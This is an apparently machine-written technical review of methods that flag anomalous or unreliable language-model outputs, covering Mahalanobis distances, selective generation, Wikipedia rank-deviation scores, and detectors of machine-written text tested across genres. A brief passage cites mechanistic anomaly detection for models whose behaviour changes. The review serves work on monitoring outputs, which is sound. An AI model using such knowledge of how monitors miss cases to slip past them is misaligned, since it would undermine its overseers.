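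All these AUROCs measure how well a score identifies the source of the input. Even a good summary of a CNN article counts as an anomaly, so flagging it raises the detector's AUROC. The decoder's states depend on both the article and the summary, so a high output score may partly reflect an unfamiliar article.

### Why legal translations passed

With an AUROC of 0.355, the detector found the legal texts more typical of the training domain than actual texts from that domain.

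Ren and colleagues suggest that overlapping vocabulary contributed to this. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% also appeared in the training data, the highest share for any test set, above even the 45.4% for held-out texts from the training domain. On an overlap measure that also counts runs of two to four words, the legal texts rank just behind the held-out ones and well ahead of every other source. Among the other sources, those with less overlap mostly had higher AUROCs. This supports the explanation, although nine test sets are too few to establish it.

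Subtracting the background made the result worse than the plain distance's 0.482. With a different collection of web text as the background, the result fell further, to 0.259. A likely reason is that legal translations are far from typical web text, so the subtraction greatly lowers their scores.

Whether the detector was wrong to let the legal texts through depends on its purpose. The translator handled these texts better than any other source, and its translations of them scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for held-out training-domain texts and 0.491 for the Koran. Letting them through is therefore right if the operator wants to catch bad translations, but an operator who wants to recognise legal documents would need another detector.

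### Deciding when to abstain

The summariser also produced plainly wrong outputs, and a common one on CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted". It produced this summary for a story about a man who fled the police by jumping into a Missouri creek and for another about a man who found a skull-shaped crisp. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest mark. The sentence is fluent and would be normal under a set of photographs, but it doesn't summarise either story.

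Rejecting everything from CNN would prevent this failure, but it would also discard summaries that were, on average, nearly as good as those of BBC articles. On a scale where 1 is best, raters gave the model's CNN/Daily Mail summaries an average of 0.624 and its BBC summaries 0.698. The dialogue summaries averaged only 0.376. Ren and colleagues therefore proposed selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds those with low predicted quality.

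Their simplest predictor converts perplexity and the relative distance into percentile ranks and adds them. A summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance would get 170 out of 200, and the system would withhold it before one that got 100. Another version uses linear regression to choose the weights, which requires some outputs with known quality scores. Both copyright summaries were among the three CNN/Daily Mail summaries that the percentile method ranked worst.

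Perplexity and the relative output distance complement each other because they are useful on different material. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of summaries that a score and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On BBC summaries, τ was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative output distance. On dialogue summaries, it was 0.068 for perplexity and 0.314 for the relative output distance. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 summaries per source.

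When Ren and colleagues pooled summaries from four sources, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the distance and 0.415 for the sum of percentile ranks. On BBC summaries alone, the sum did no better than perplexity. Adding the distance will therefore probably help little when nearly all inputs come from the training domain.

For translations, the distance mainly helped separate good sources from bad ones. Within a single source it was only weakly related to quality, and for the Koran its τ was slightly negative. Adding it to perplexity still raised the pooled τ from 0.286 to about 0.36, slightly above the 0.336 of COMET, a separate neural network trained on human judgements of translations.

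Ren and colleagues also plotted the average quality of the remaining outputs as the system withheld more of them. For summaries, the area under this curve was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.478 with the percentile method and 0.481 with regression. The gains over perplexity are modest, but the system withheld outputs in a sensible order. It withheld the dialogue and Reddit summaries first, and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail summaries until it was withholding about 30% of the total. Among translations, it withheld the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and legal texts were among the last.

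### One Gaussian for several kinds of output

A Gaussian has a single peak, but normal outputs may form several clusters. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) argues that this makes the Mahalanobis distance unsuitable for text generation. Its two-dimensional plots of a translation model's encoder states show several clusters.

Suppose, in one dimension, that half of all normal outputs are contracts clustered around −5 and half are limericks clustered around 5, with a variance of 1 in each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An output at 0, halfway between a contract and a limerick, is five standard deviations from the center of either cluster, yet its distance is 0, the most normal score possible. A typical limerick at 5 scores 25/26, or about 0.96.

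Image and text classifiers avoid this by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class, but Darrin and colleagues point out that generated text has no obvious classes. An operator who knew the domains could fit a Gaussian to each one, but would need a lot of data. The translator's embeddings have 512 coordinates, so an invertible covariance matrix requires at least 513 examples per domain, and a reliable one requires many more. Ren and colleagues used 100,000 examples.

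Darrin and colleagues propose comparing each output with its nearest reference example. They average the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary over all the steps of an output to get a single distribution q, and do the same for each reference example to get a set of distributions p. They then measure the Rényi divergence between q and each p:

D(p‖q) = (1/(α−1)) · log Σ pᵢ^α · qᵢ^(1−α)

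The sum runs over the vocabulary, and α controls how much weight unlikely tokens get. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. The anomaly score is the smallest divergence from any reference example, so an output scores low if it is near either cluster and high if it lies between them. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs the model's internal states. A simpler version uses no reference examples and compares each step's probabilities with a uniform distribution.

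Their tests included translators given a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, translators given unfamiliar subject matter, and a chatbot given unexpected kinds of conversation. They also tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose makers had not specifically trained it on German. The AUROCs were:

| Change in the input | Plain Mahalanobis distance | Nearest reference | No reference |
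|---|---|---|---|
| Different language | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Different subject matter | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Different kind of conversation | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| German input to BLOOMZ | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The nearest-reference method did better than the single Gaussian in three of the four comparisons, most clearly on subject matter, but worse on languages. Having several clusters therefore seems to weaken the Mahalanobis distance without making it useless. For translation, Darrin and colleagues tested only the plain distance on encoder states, so their results don't show how the relative output distance would have compared.

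They also checked whether filtering improved the average quality of the remaining translations, using BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. With unfamiliar subject matter, the average over all texts was 46.2 before filtering. The Mahalanobis filter removed 63% of the unfamiliar texts, and the average fell to 45.4. The nearest-reference filter removed a similar share and left the average at 46.3. Both filters discarded texts that the model translated nearly as well as familiar ones, a problem similar to the one with legal texts. Filtering by the likelihood of the output was worse at detecting unfamiliar texts but raised the average to 50.9.

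### Tests on newer language models

This scheme is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots because they have no single training domain to use as a reference. Their training data is enormous and usually private, and a model may perform badly on parts of it. Recent tests have also mostly measured whether distance can identify wrong answers, which is a different question.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which compares the gain in average quality from withholding the most suspicious outputs with the gain from a perfect ordering. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The plain and relative distances, computed on whole-output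 embeddings, mostly scored around 0 or below. They scored higher on a set of school mathematics problems, but still did no better than the probability of the output.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) found much the same. It compared 46 scores for detecting answers that were wrong, were unsupported or accepted a false premise, using three models and four tasks. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In one combination, counting the tokens in the answer worked better than any of the 46 scores.

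A plausible explanation from Agnimo and colleagues is that a false answer comes from the same model as a true one and need not look unusual. A sentence that gives the wrong year for a battle may be as typical as one that gives the right year. They add that the choice of background text and layer may also matter. They tested Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2, which are old and small by 2026 standards, because people had already labelled those models' answers. These results are consistent with the earlier success at recognising unfamiliar sources, but they suggest that recognising a source is a poor substitute for checking an answer.

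The distance works better with a narrower reference. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted their Gaussians only to tokens from answers that met a quality standard, measured each new token's distance at every layer of the model, and averaged over tokens. They then trained a linear regression to predict quality from these distances and the output's probability. With relative distances, the regression had a rejection ratio of 0.353 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.277 for output probability alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ratios were 0.816 and 0.405.

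Two papers also use correct answers as a reference. *LPDS* (2026) measures a response's distance from the model's correct responses to variations of the same problem, so the baseline is specific to that problem. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures distances from both correct and incorrect predictions, then combines them with the model's confidence to help decide when the model should abstain. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to look for changed behaviour.

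A narrow reference is less useful outside its own domain. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their regression on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, its rejection ratio fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 from output probability alone. A hybrid that combined the two signals differently reached 0.283. Vazhentsev and colleagues advise caution when using the method outside its training domains.

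## One Wikipedia word table applied to five kinds of text

The opposite approach is to use a single, very broad reference. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) is an extreme example. It ranks every token by its frequency in a 4-billion-token copy of Wikipedia, then uses this one table to score text from any model in any domain. The score needs only the text, though it can also use the model's token probabilities when the provider supplies them. Scoring takes about 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor, so an operator could score every output and send the suspicious ones to slower checks.

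The paper is a company preprint from April 2026. Both authors are principals of Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company preparing a patent application on the method, and of Castle Ridge Asset Management, which owns shares in Evolutionairy AI. The paper calls its method Ranking Inference, and Castle Ridge lists a "Ranking Inference Engine" among the technologies in its trading system. There seems to be no independent test of the score yet, although the company has released its code and table, and other researchers have studied the curve they are based on.

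### The curve behind the table

Zipf's law states that the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank. The second most common word therefore appears about half as often as the first. In 1953 Benoit Mandelbrot derived a more general curve:

f(r) = C / (r + q)^s

Here f(r) is the frequency of the token at rank r, and C is a scaling constant. The exponent s controls how quickly frequency falls among the rarer tokens, and q flattens the curve among the most common ones. Zipf's law is the case where q = 0 and s = 1, in which the most common word appears 10 times as often as the tenth. With q = 3 and s still 1, it appears only 13/4 = 3.25 times as often. Changing q has little effect on rarer words, and in both cases the word at rank 1,000 appears about 10 times as often as the word at rank 10,000.

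Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin fitted this curve to outputs from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model continued 20 prompts in each of five domains: news, biomedical text, legal text, code and social media. They fitted the curve six times per model, once for each domain and once for all five together. In 34 of the 36 fits, the curve explained more than 94% of the variance in log frequency.

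But a close fit is weak evidence that a text is normal. According to *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025), even a purely random process produces token frequencies with this kind of tail. In *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) generated long texts at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. At high temperatures the smaller models wrote gibberish, but new tokens appeared in it at about the same rate as in natural text.

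### Why "phosphorylation" scores 14 bits

To score individual tokens, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin compare a token's rank in the Wikipedia table with its rank in the passage. They call the result rank deviation:

Δ = log₂(global rank / local rank)

A word like "the", at or near the top of both rankings, has a rank deviation of about 0. Each doubling of the ratio adds one bit.

Their example is "phosphorylation", the addition of a phosphate group to a molecule, which has a global rank of about 45,000. If a short biochemistry paragraph uses the word three times, its local rank might be 3. The ratio is then 15,000, and the rank deviation is log₂(15,000), or about 13.9 bits, which is very large for a word that belongs in the paragraph.

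Linguists use the same property to find technical vocabulary. *Measuring mono-word termhood by rank difference via corpus comparison* (2008) compared the ranks of words in Hong Kong legal texts with their ranks in the British National Corpus, a general collection. Of the 1,000 words with the highest scores, 97.0% were legal terms. *ATR4S* (2016), a toolkit for this task, includes a similar measure called Weirdness, which divides a word's relative frequency in a specialised collection by its relative frequency in a general one. A high score on either measure means that a word is typical of its domain, which is nearly the opposite of an anomaly.

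The choice of background matters here too. In *An Improved Corpus Comparison Approach to Domain Specific Term Recognition*, Liu and Kit compared individual Hong Kong ordinances with the other ordinances instead of with general English. On the 30 ordinances they checked by hand, an average of 75% of the top-ranked words were real terms, compared with 67% for a frequency ratio against the British National Corpus. A better initial weighting of the words raised this average from 75% to 83%.

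Short passages also inflate rank deviation. If a paragraph contains only 100 different tokens, no local rank can exceed 100. A token with global rank 45,000 then scores at least log₂(450), or 8.8 bits, even if it appears only once.

### A trust weight for each domain

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin try to correct for domain by changing how much weight the Wikipedia table gets. For each domain, they measured the rank deviation of every token in a sample of existing text, such as news articles, PubMed abstracts or Reddit posts. They set the table's weight, β, to one over the variance of those deviations. If normal text in a domain often departs from Wikipedia, the variance is high and the table gets less weight.

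| Domain | Trust weight β | Variance | Mean rank deviation (bits) | Tokens in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.116 | 8.62 | 2.05 | 13,025 |
| Legal | 0.102 | 9.78 | 2.37 | 14,327 |
| Social media | 0.101 | 9.87 | 2.63 | 13,851 |
| Biomedical | 0.091 | 11.05 | 2.89 | 14,981 |
| Code | 0.051 | 19.52 | 5.10 | 20,694 |

The weight enters a score that combines two sources of surprise:

E = −log P_model(token | context) − β · log P_table(token)

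P_model is the probability the language model gave the token in its context. P_table is the probability the Mandelbrot curve gives the token based only on its Wikipedia rank, so P_table is the same in every context.

Suppose a model gives "phosphorylation" a probability of 1/2 (1 bit of surprise) and the table gives it about 1 in 500,000 (19 bits). With β = 1, the paper's default, the score is 1 + 19 = 20. With the biomedical weight, it is 1 + 0.091 × 19 = 2.7. It would be 3.2 with the news weight and 2.0 with the code weight.

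Suppose a fairly common word appears in the wrong place, with 8 bits of surprise from the model and 10 from the table. With β = 1 it scores 18, so "phosphorylation" looks more anomalous. With the biomedical weight it scores 8.9, well above the 2.7 for "phosphorylation". This ranking is better, but any weight below about 0.78 produces it. All five measured weights are far below that, so they all rank the two words the same way in this example.

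The size of the weight also depends partly on the choice of units. If Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin had measured rank deviation in natural logarithms instead of bits, the variances would be about half as large and every weight about 2.1 times as large, so the same data would give a different balance between the model and the table.

### Testing the weights

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin tested the weights on three benchmarks of false or unsupported statements. They scored each benchmark with β = 1 and again with the weight of the domain they judged closest. FRANK contains news summaries in which people have marked the errors, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite misconceptions, and HaluEval covers dialogue, summaries and question answering.

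| Benchmark slice | AUROC with β = 1 | AUROC with matched weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 0.557 | 0.529 | −0.028 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.529 | 0.558 | +0.029 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.520 | 0.535 | +0.015 |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.519 | 0.524 | +0.005 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.570 | 0.548 | −0.022 |

The changes average almost zero, and every AUROC in the table is close to chance. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin nevertheless describe the mixed pattern as "exactly what the calibration view predicts". They argue that the weights help on text far from an encyclopaedia, such as dialogue, and weren't needed on FRANK because news is already close to Wikipedia. They attribute the fall on HaluEval's questions to a quirk of that benchmark, whose false answers are much longer than its correct ones.

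Their explanation for the drop on FRANK doesn't fit their measurements. They present β as a measured estimate of how much weight the table should get, and the estimate for news is 0.116, about a ninth of the default. If that estimate were right, FRANK should have improved when they adopted it. TruthfulQA, for which they used the social media weight of 0.101, improved by about as much as FRANK fell. The two weights differ by only 13%, which is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

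The test also changes two things at once, cutting the weight in every domain to roughly a tenth of the default or less and giving the domains slightly different weights. Comparing the matched weights with a common weight, such as 0.1, would show whether the differences between domains matter, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The paper also has no benchmark for code, where the weight differs most from the others.

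Even a clear gain would not have shown whether the weights make scores from different domains comparable under one threshold, because each slice uses a single weight and its AUROC compares items only with other items in the same slice. That comparability is the reason to want a conditional baseline.

### A weight does not set a false positive rate

The published means and variances allow a rough check of this. Suppose an operator scores tokens on rank deviation alone, and deviations in each domain follow a bell curve with the mean and variance in the table of weights. The operator sets one threshold that flags 1% of normal news tokens. This threshold is 8.9 bits without weights, or 1.03 if the operator multiplies each deviation by its domain's weight.

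| Domain | Normal tokens flagged without weights | Normal tokens flagged with weights |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1% | 1% |
| Legal | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Social media | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Biomedical | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Code | 20% | 0.03% |

The weights remove the excess false alarms in code, but they overcorrect so far that in practice the detector would never flag any code. A code token would need a deviation of about 20 bits to cross the weighted threshold, and rank deviation cannot exceed about 17 bits because the Llama 3.1 tokeniser used for the table has about 128,000 tokens.

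The method overshoots because it divides by the variance. Under the same assumptions, subtracting the domain's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would flag 1% of normal tokens in every domain. Real deviations won't follow a bell curve this closely, but an operator who knows the domain could avoid that assumption by setting a threshold from calibration examples, as some detectors of machine-written text do.

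*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) does include this step in another fast score for detecting false statements. It measures a model's uncertainty at each token, combines the average and maximum, and compares the result with a calibrated reference distribution. The paper claims formal guarantees on the error rate.

### The missing measurement for fiction

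Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say that β should be small for creative writing, where large departures from the table are normal, and larger for clinical, legal or encyclopaedic text, but they measured no fiction or poetry. Their biomedical sample got a lower weight than Reddit posts, which suggests that intuitions about formal and informal writing don't reliably predict the variance.

Fiction might not get a low weight at all. Most of a typical story consists of common words, and the unusual material may be a few invented names. Suppose that 97% of a story's tokens have a mean deviation of 2 bits and a variance of 7, and that the other 3% belong to invented names and all deviate by 12 bits. The overall variance is

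0.97 × 7 + 0.97 × 0.03 × (12 − 2)² = 9.7,

which gives a weight of 0.103, practically the same as for legal text. The weighted deviation of each name is then 12 × 0.103 = 1.24, still above the threshold of 1.03. A variance taken over all tokens barely registers the few that would cause the false alarms.

Tokenisers break unfamiliar words into fragments, so an invented name may have no rank of its own. Its score would then depend on how common its fragments are.

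The closest available measurement comes from *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026), which compared about 31,000 words of *The Education of Henry Adams* with a "memoir" of similar length generated by ChatGPT. Fitting the Mandelbrot curve to single words gave q = 1.02 and s = 1.00 for Adams, and q = 1.44 and s = 1.09 for ChatGPT. Both pairs lie within the ranges Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin found for model outputs across their five domains, although they counted tokens instead of words.

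The two memoirs differed much more in their phrases. Distinct four-word sequences made up 98.9% of the total for Adams and 75.6% for ChatGPT, which used "despite these challenges" 16 times. Massaro compared only one book of each kind, which can't establish how literary prose behaves in general. But the comparison shows that a table of single tokens can miss a text's most obvious oddity, since none of the words in "despite these challenges" is rare.

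### False claims in ordinary words

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin are open about what the score can't detect. They divide errors into three tiers according to how much trace an error leaves in the choice of words:

| Tier | Typical errors | AUROC they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names that aren't in the source, rare words, invented quantities | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| 1.5 | Wrong relations or circumstances, some substitutions | 0.55 to 0.65 |
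| 2 | False claims and bad reasoning in ordinary vocabulary | 0.50 |

A summary that introduces an obscure person who isn't in the article is a Tier 1 error. A false scientific claim in correct terminology is a Tier 2 error. The score can't detect the Tier 2 error because the table has no information about whether a sentence is true.

The results with β = 1 broadly follow this order. On FRANK, the AUROC was 0.646 for names and other entities missing from the article and 0.562 for entity substitutions, with no significant signal for errors in what a pronoun refers to. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.940 for a category of errors about time, but only 0.42 to 0.45 for categories such as science, politics and psychology. That is slightly worse than guessing, so the false answers in those categories looked a little more ordinary than the true ones. The category figures are rough because TruthfulQA's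 817 questions are split across 38 categories, an average of about 21 each.

A further experiment suggests that the score works mainly by detecting rare names. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin extracted 550 names of people, organisations and places from 500 FRANK summaries and tried to identify the 66 that shared no content words with the source article. Rarity in Wikipedia alone gave an AUROC of 0.622. Comparing a name's global rank with its rank in the source gave 0.580, and including the model's probability gave 0.606. They haven't tested whether the Mandelbrot curve improves on plain Wikipedia word counts. For single tokens it can't change the ranking, because the curve always gives a rarer token a lower probability.

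This makes the score a poor match for fiction. An unfamiliar name is a useful warning in a news summary, where every name should come from the article, but in a short story it may not be an error.

Slower fact-checking methods that generate several answers and compare them reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on relevant benchmarks, according to the same paper, compared with about 0.58 for this score. The score is estimated in the paper to be up to 100,000 times faster, though the two were not timed on the same machine. That speed could justify using the table as a first filter for rare names, but the filter would let through most false claims in ordinary language.

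### Domain moves the curve more than the model does

The paper's most useful finding for setting baselines is that the fitted frequency curves differed more between domains within one model than between models within one domain. For example, the curve for a GPT-5.1 news text was closer to the curve for a Qwen 2.5 7B news text than to the curve for GPT-5.1 code. A detector with a separate reference for each domain would therefore address this variation directly, while one with a separate reference for each model would leave most of it uncorrected.

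Other work partly supports this. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025) found that both human and machine-written texts vary in style across domains, and that newer models show similar amounts of variation to one another. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and machine-written text on nine datasets. The machine-written text used its core vocabulary more evenly in eight of them, but in a collection of scientific articles the human text used its core vocabulary slightly more evenly.

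Sampling settings can also matter. Mikhaylovskiy tested eleven open-weight models and found that temperature affected the frequency curve much more than architecture or training data did. Zipf's law held reasonably well only within a narrow range of temperatures, usually near 1 for base models and higher for models trained to follow instructions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin got good fits at 0.7, below that range. This may be because they pooled answers to many prompts, which keeps introducing new vocabulary, while Mikhaylovskiy generated single texts of at least 24,000 tokens, which could become repetitive.

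These influences complicate two other uses that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose. The first is identifying a model by its values of q and s. With all domains pooled, q ranged from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1, and resampling a model's outputs changed it by only 0.03 to 0.10. But every model answered the same prompts, and in individual domains q ranged from 0.04 to 5.81. An auditor who collected mostly code from one model and mostly news from another could easily mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference between models.

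The second proposal is to track q and s over a moving window of recent outputs and investigate when they shift. The paper doesn't test this. A change in what users ask for could look like drift in the model. Running a fixed set of prompts at a fixed temperature would avoid this confusion but would miss changes that appear only in real conversations.

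## Detectors of machine-written text on eight kinds of web writing

Detectors of machine-written text treat human writing as normal and flag text that a language model generated. Their purpose differs from that of the detectors described so far, because they count a generated text as an anomaly even if it is exactly what the user asked for. They are a useful comparison because researchers have tested them on thousands of human texts sorted by genre. These tests give a false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly attributed to a machine, for poems, recipes, news and other kinds of writing.

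The anomaly here is usually text that is too predictable, because language models tend to choose probable tokens more often than people do. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used one language model to measure average perplexity, which was 9.09 for human texts, 5.01 for GPT-4's and 3.39 for ChatGPT's. The simplest detector therefore flags any text with low perplexity.

### When the prompt is odd

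Perplexity alone is misleading when someone asks a model for something strange. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, January 2024), which introduced the Binoculars detector, gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Human text rarely combines these subjects, so a second model given the answer without the request assigns a very low probability to its combination of words. The answer therefore has high perplexity, and a detector that looks for low perplexity classifies it as human. The detector rarely has the prompt, which would explain the odd words.

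Binoculars deals with this by comparing how surprising a text is with how surprising one would expect it to be. It uses two closely related language models with the same vocabulary, called the observer and the performer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the observer and the performer give to each possible next token, in light of the tokens before it. The score is

B = [ Σᵢ −log p₂(xᵢ) ] / [ Σᵢ Σᵥ −p₁(v) · log p₂(v) ]

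The numerator sums the performer's surprisal (negative log-probability) for each token in the text, so dividing it by the text's length gives the log of perplexity. In the denominator, the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It gives the performer's average surprisal if the next token were drawn from the observer's distribution, which is called cross-entropy. Binoculars flags text with a low ratio, which means the text is more predictable than its context would suggest.

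These invented figures, averaged per token, show the effect:

| Text | Actual surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text, ordinary prompt | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Machine text, capybara prompt | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Human news report | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

A detector that flags actual surprise below 2.2 catches the first text but misses the capybara text, which by this measure looks even more human than the news report. A detector that flags ratios below 0.9 catches both machine texts. After the astrophysicist capybara appears, both models' predictions become less certain, so the expected surprise rises along with the actual surprise.

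Binoculars computes its denominator from the text itself, so the denominator works as a conditional baseline that needs neither the prompt nor a domain label. The correction is only partial, because an odd word in a predictable sentence has high actual surprise but low expected surprise. The ratio improves only over the following words, and only if the odd word makes them harder to predict.

### Thresholds for poems and for news

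RAID, a benchmark from May 2024, can be used to test detectors across genres. Dugan and colleagues collected nearly 15,000 human texts of eight kinds: abstracts of scientific papers, plot summaries of books, BBC news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and introductions to Wikipedia articles. They then had eleven language models write new texts from the same titles. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the recall figures are out of date, but the false positive rates depend only on the detectors and the human texts.

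Dugan and colleagues first ran twelve detectors at common thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the four neural detectors, which are language models further trained to classify text, flagged 2.9%, 3.5%, 6.6% and 15.8% of human texts. Only the last exceeded 10% at this or any of the higher thresholds, although the paper describes the false positive rates of neural detectors as often over 10%. Some detectors that calculate a statistic from a model's probabilities did far worse. At 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of human texts, and GLTR, which counts how many tokens are among a model's top predictions, flagged 99.3%. Their scores aren't probabilities of machine authorship, so 0.5 has no special meaning for them. Binoculars flagged none, because in the form used here its scores rarely get that high.

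Dugan and colleagues next looked for the score threshold that would flag 5% of human texts in each genre. A higher score means a text looks more machine-written.

| Genre | RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | RADAR | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.077 |
| Abstracts | 0.055 | 0.310 | 0.092 |
| Wikipedia | 0.379 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Reddit | 0.477 | 0.695 | 0.099 |
| Reviews | 0.539 | 0.997 | 0.097 |
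| Books | 0.586 | 0.174 | 0.085 |
| Recipes | 0.916 | 0.016 | 0.094 |
| Poetry | 0.998 | 0.457 | 0.084 |

The first column shows thresholds for a small neural detector trained on GPT-2's output. One human poem in twenty scores 0.998 or more on it, so the news threshold of 0.032 would flag many more poems than the intended 5%. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, has its highest threshold for film reviews and its lowest for recipes. The order of the genres therefore differs between detectors, so an operator can't assume that poetry always needs the highest threshold. The thresholds for Binoculars vary much less, as expected if its denominator absorbs some of the differences between genres.

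Setting a separate threshold for each genre keeps the false positive rate at a chosen level, but recall may fall sharply if the scores don't separate human from machine-written text. At a 5% false positive rate, RADAR detects 88.0% of machine-written news but only 14.1% of machine-written film reviews, because so many human reviews score close to the maximum.

Binoculars had much steadier recall, ranging from 76.6% on recipes to 83.7% on book summaries. On poetry its recall was 81.0%, compared with 34.8% for GLTR and 23.9% for the small GPT-2 detector. The poetry result is consistent with the argument about odd prompts, since poems also contain unexpected words. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because GLTR used GPT-2 small and Binoculars used a pair of much larger models.

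Binoculars' recall was steady across genres but not across generators. Hans and colleagues had reported that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's output at an FPR of 0.01%. In RAID, at an FPR of 5%, it caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of those from MPT, an open model. Generation settings mattered even more. On news, its recall ranged from 100% for GPT-4, when the model always chose the most probable token, to 0.1% for Mistral 7B with random sampling and a penalty on repeated words. The Mistral settings remove the predictability that Binoculars uses to identify machine-written text.

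### Why recipes were easy

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same eight genres. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors, and the organisers added four older ones for comparison. The teams knew all the genres and generators in advance and could train on examples of each. The organisers again set a separate threshold for each genre to give a 5% FPR, and the percentages below are recall at those thresholds.

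| Genre | Average of all 27 detectors | Best entry | Binoculars | One weak entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 58.1% | 99.3% | 80.1% | 5.1% |
| Wikipedia | 66.6% | 99.8% | 76.5% | 3.6% |
| Reviews | 67.7% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 3.1% |
| Reddit | 68.4% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 40.5% |
| News | 70.7% | 99.9% | 80.7% | 4.6% |
| Books | 71.8% | 99.4% | 82.8% | 7.3% |
| Abstracts | 74.6% | 99.9% | 76.0% | 83.1% |
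| Recipes | 78.5% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 98.8% |

Poetry was the hardest genre on average and recipes the easiest. Dugan and colleagues suggest that poems use unusual words, which makes even a machine-written poem look improbable, while recipes and abstracts follow formulas. But the best entry did no worse on poetry than on the other genres, so the difficulty seems to affect mainly detectors that haven't learned from enough machine-written poems.

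The recipes may also have been easy to classify because of their formatting. Dugan and colleagues found that all of the generated recipes had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. Human abstracts contained line breaks that the generated ones lacked. The weak entry in the last column did well on these two genres and badly on nearly everything else, which suggests that it had learned formatting and little about the writing.

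The organisers removed the most obvious clues from the data and trained a detector on the original and cleaned versions. Its score fell modestly, from 92.67 to 89.67, and they say they don't yet know how much formatting contributed to the high scores. This matters for setting baselines by genre, because a low error rate in one genre may come from how the examples were collected. A person who numbers the steps of their own recipe could be much more likely to be falsely accused than the benchmark indicates.

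### A separate model for each section of a website

A website usually knows whether somebody has posted a recipe, a review or a forum comment, so it can use a baseline for that domain without guessing which one it is. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) build a detector that relies on this knowledge. They treat RAID's eight genres as the sections of an imaginary site and aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

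The detectors start from the Binoculars score B, reversed as z = 1 − B so that a high value means machine text. Some of the machine-written test texts were edited to evade detection, so NormDetect first cleans every text to undo some of those edits.

The next step uses eight statistics from the same two language models, including the two parts of the ratio, how evenly surprise is spread through the text, and the text's length. For each section, Cui and colleagues train a small classifier, called a head, to turn these statistics into a value h between 0 and 1. They first express each statistic as a number of standard deviations from the section's average, so that a recipe is compared with other recipes. They train the heads on 5,692 labelled texts, both human and machine-written.

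The final score is a weighted average of the two parts:

s = (1 − κ) · (z − μ_z)/σ_z + κ · (h − μ_h)/σ_h

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each part across the training texts, and κ is the weight of the head. Cui and colleagues tried several values of κ in five rounds, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. They rejected any value that gave a human FPR above 0.5% in any round, then chose κ = 0.4, which had the best recall of those left.

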